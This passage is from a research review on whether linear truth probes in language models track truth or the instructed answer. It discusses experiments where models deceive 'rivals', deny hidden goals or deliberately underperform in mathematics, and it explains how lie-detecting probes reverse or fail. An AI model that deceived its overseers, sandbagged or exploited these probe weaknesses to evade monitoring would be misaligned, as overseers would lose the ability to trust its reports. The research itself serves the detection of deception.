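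Probes in the middle layers usually kept predicting Alice's answers in Bob's contexts, while probes in later layers sometimes switched to Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe's lead over chance was at least 95% of its lead at the best layer. This rule uses only questions like those in the fitting data, so it requires no examples of the model answering falsely. They also trained a probe with correct labels in Bob's contexts, which reached an AUROC of 0.862 on his hard questions, compared with 0.867 in Alice's contexts. A probe could therefore still read the correct answer in Bob's contexts, so another probe's failure there does not show that the model no longer represented it.

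This is good evidence for the optimistic view, but the conditions were favourable. A name in the prompt indicated when the model would make errors, and the model had learned to be truthful on questions like those in the orientation set. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which there is no equivalent of Alice because the model never uses a mechanism that tracks truth, but the mechanism it does use gives correct answers to every question that people can check.

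Bob's answers are also not the opposite of the truth. A probe that reproduced them would have an average AUROC of about 0.53 against the true labels, so a probe that tracked the model's output would usually look like noise rather than a truth probe with its sign reversed.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

For *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu designed a game in which the expected answer can be the opposite of the truth. The system prompt states a secret bit, for instance that an "access flag" is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the real value and a rival the other one. Each prompt also assigns one letter to 0 and another to 1, and the assignment changes from trial to trial.

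Jayabahu trained some models with rewards for playing this way and only instructed others to do so. He then fitted supervised probes to the activations just before the answer. The bit and the prescribed answer are equal on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so on ally trials a probe trained to predict the bit is the same as one trained to predict the prescribed answer.

It follows that the probe's two AUROCs on rival trials, one for the bit and one for the prescribed answer, must sum to one. Take a random trial in which the bit is 1 and a random trial in which it is 0. With ties counted as half, the AUROC for the bit is

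P(the 1-trial scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

For the prescribed answer, the trials exchange roles, and the AUROC is

P(the 0-trial scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

In any pair of trials, either one scores higher or they tie, so the two AUROCs sum to one. An AUROC of 0.006 for the bit is therefore the same finding as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This proof holds for any probe, but it doesn't determine which AUROC will be high.

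The experiments show that either can be. The table gives AUROCs for the bit on rival trials, at the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
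| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a linear probe fitted on both kinds of trial could read the bit perfectly, so training had not taught the model to hide or discard the truth, even though the 0.006 alone might suggest it had.

The last two models did not invert. They had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, which is false about half the time, although the task still prescribed the opposite of the bit. Inverted probes may therefore follow what the model will say rather than what the task prescribes, but the experiments don't settle this.

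The rate of false answers does not reliably predict whether a sign will reverse. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe kept an AUROC of 1.000 until the model was deceiving rivals on more than 90% of trials, after which the AUROC collapsed. For the instructed Gemma model, the sign inverted at about 80%.

The reversals also came late in the network, as with Bob. In the rewarded Gemma runs, the ally-fitted probe was intact through layer 16 of 42 and had begun to degrade by layer 24. In the run Jayabahu describes in most detail, its AUROC was zero from layer 29 on.

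### Why reversing the probe is no cure

Flipping the sign would raise the AUROC on rival trials from 0.006 to 0.994, but it would also make the probe almost perfectly wrong on ally trials, where it had been right. A researcher could use one sign for allies and another for rivals, but only by knowing in advance when the model will answer falsely, which is often what the probe is meant to detect.

Adding the user's role to the probe doesn't help either, as long as the probe stays linear. Write the expected answer as 1 or −1, and the role as 1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. A linear probe that reads only these two features gives each trial the score

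a × answer + b × role + c

When the bit is 1, the scores are a + b + c for an ally and −a − b + c for a rival. When the bit is 0, they are −a + b + c and a − b + c. Each pair adds up to 2c, so no choice of weights can make both scores for a bit of 1 higher than both scores for a bit of 0.

The probe fitted on both kinds of trial must use something else, such as a separate representation of the bit. It is not the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, because the cosine between the two directions would then be −1, and in four rewarded models it was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer.

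### Equal on honest trials, opposite on dishonest ones

In another experiment, Jayabahu left the weights of Llama-3.1-8B unchanged and varied only the instruction about rivals, using 15 versions. He fitted one probe on the ally trials of a reference version and kept it frozen for the other 14. He also fitted a new probe on the ally trials of each version. On rival trials, the AUROCs of the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of the frozen probe ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

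On one version, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The researcher could not have learned which probe to trust from any validation on honest answers.

Freezing a probe does not always solve the problem. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial and then frozen fell to 0.282 in a version of the game where the model had to work out the bit itself.

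A harder version of the task addresses the study's main weakness, which is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 may be reading a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything the model has concluded. In the harder version, the model has to compare two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues, under a rule that may ask for the larger or the smaller. With an instructed Gemma model, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which counts against simple copying. But none of the models in this version deceived rivals reliably, and the ally-fitted probes fell only to 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in a Qwen model. The near-total reversal has so far appeared only when the prompt stated the bit and the answers were one letter long.

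In the comparison between 0.006 and 1.000, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had about 700 examples instead of about 350, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data rather than from having correct labels for the rival trials. More importantly, someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying has no labelled lies to train on.

### Probes that follow the instruction

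The same confusion appears with longer answers and larger models. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They tested eight earlier probes on the characters' false answers and the same models' correct answers as ordinary assistants. Most probes looked good at first, but the two groups could be told apart by their system prompts alone. When they put both the false and correct answers after the same character's prompt, several probes fell below chance.

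To find out why, they built a test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction. The model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Correct answer breaks instruction |
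|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus answers under an instruction to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on the bracket test. The eighth scored 0.956 but was almost perfectly reversed on another test, so it was no more trustworthy. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe (last row) was trained on data that included yes-no questions with an instruction always to give the factually incorrect answer. They labelled both possible answers by their actual truth, so truth no longer coincided with obedience in the training data.

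The probe in the first row held up well on the character test, so a researcher who had run only that test would have wrongly thought its sign safe. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests for confusions of this kind but scored 0.171 on the characters' answers, so there must be other confusions that nobody has identified.

Smaller models show the same pattern. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* summarises *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* as finding that probes tracked the instructed output rather than the truth when models were told to deceive.

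Probes can also fail without reversing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", which makes false statements the expected ones. Probes trained on ordinary facts had an AUROC of about 0.55 for truth, and therefore about 0.45 for the expected answer, so they tracked neither well.

The best recent evidence that probes may track truth rather than the expected answer comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tested models trained to deny a hidden goal. Probes separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 in five of eight models. The lowest AUROC was 0.63, for a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each model and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" before reading the activations, so these were not simple probes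 whose sign was fixed using easy facts.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found that models encode whether a mathematical problem is solvable along one direction, and what they will output about its solvability along another. A probe could therefore in principle read the first without the second. But the second was easier to decode in every model tested, so a search that favours prominent features may well find it instead.

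### What the impossibility results rule out

Theorems also support the pessimistic view. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem that Christiano and colleagues described. It defines an honest answer as the value the system considers most probable. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and an "evaluation simulator" is a system that answers with its prediction of the evaluator's guess instead of its own.

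They prove that if, during training, the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system becomes an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, because the simulator behaves exactly like an honest system on all the training data.

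The second theorem is the closer match to a probe oriented on honest answers. It depends on several assumptions:

- The feedback depends only on the system's behaviour.
- The training procedure has no preference among systems that perform equally well.
- The system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so each question has a clear meaning for both.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how often training will go wrong. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on a system's internals to future work.

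*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result, that supervisors with limited resources who see only text can't distinguish a system that is honest about what it knows from one that makes up plausible answers. It proposes giving the supervisor internal signals that the model can't control independently under standard training. A probe is an attempt to supply such a signal, but the ally-and-rival game shows that access to activations is not enough, because someone still has to establish what the signal means.

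Neither paper proves that truth probes must fail. Choosing a probe only by its score on honest examples resembles the procedure in Friedl and colleagues' second theorem, because a truth probe and an expected-answer probe score equally well on those examples. But probing methods favour linear directions, the top-component method favours large variance, and the researcher can favour middle layers. These biases helped with Bob, but they don't guarantee that a probe tracks truth. The near-perfect reversals in the bracket test occurred even though von Klinski and colleagues chose layers by validation, which mostly selected middle layers.

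*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes removing the ambiguity during training instead. Its system would use different syntax for facts and for things people say, so a user could ask about a fact without asking what a person would say about it. This would cover only knowledge that the system can express in words.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

The evidence so far suggests that models often retain a readable representation of the truth while answering falsely, but a direction whose sign was fixed on honest answers tracks the truth in some settings and the model's output in others. A decisive test would fix the sign on honest answers, then apply the frozen probe, without flipping it, to lies the model was not instructed to tell. The model should have to infer the facts rather than copy them from the prompt. An AUROC near one across many models and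 kinds of deception would support the view that the sign tracks truth, and one near zero would support the view that it tracks the expected answer. CCS and the top-component method especially need this test, because most of the recent results are for supervised probes.

The test also requires evidence that the model knows the truth. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie for such experiments may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A probe that agreed with a false answer might then correctly reflect the model's belief. To address this, von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt and dropped questions on which the answers disagreed with the facts.

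A researcher can look for aliasing with the label-free check for reversals during a conversation. If changing "ally" to "rival" flips the sign of the difference between two answers' scores, the direction tracks something other than truth.

The conjunction test can also catch a probe that follows answers opposite to the truth, but not one that follows a character with consistent false beliefs. A direction that passes both checks when a model is told to state falsehoods could still reverse when the model deceives without being told to.
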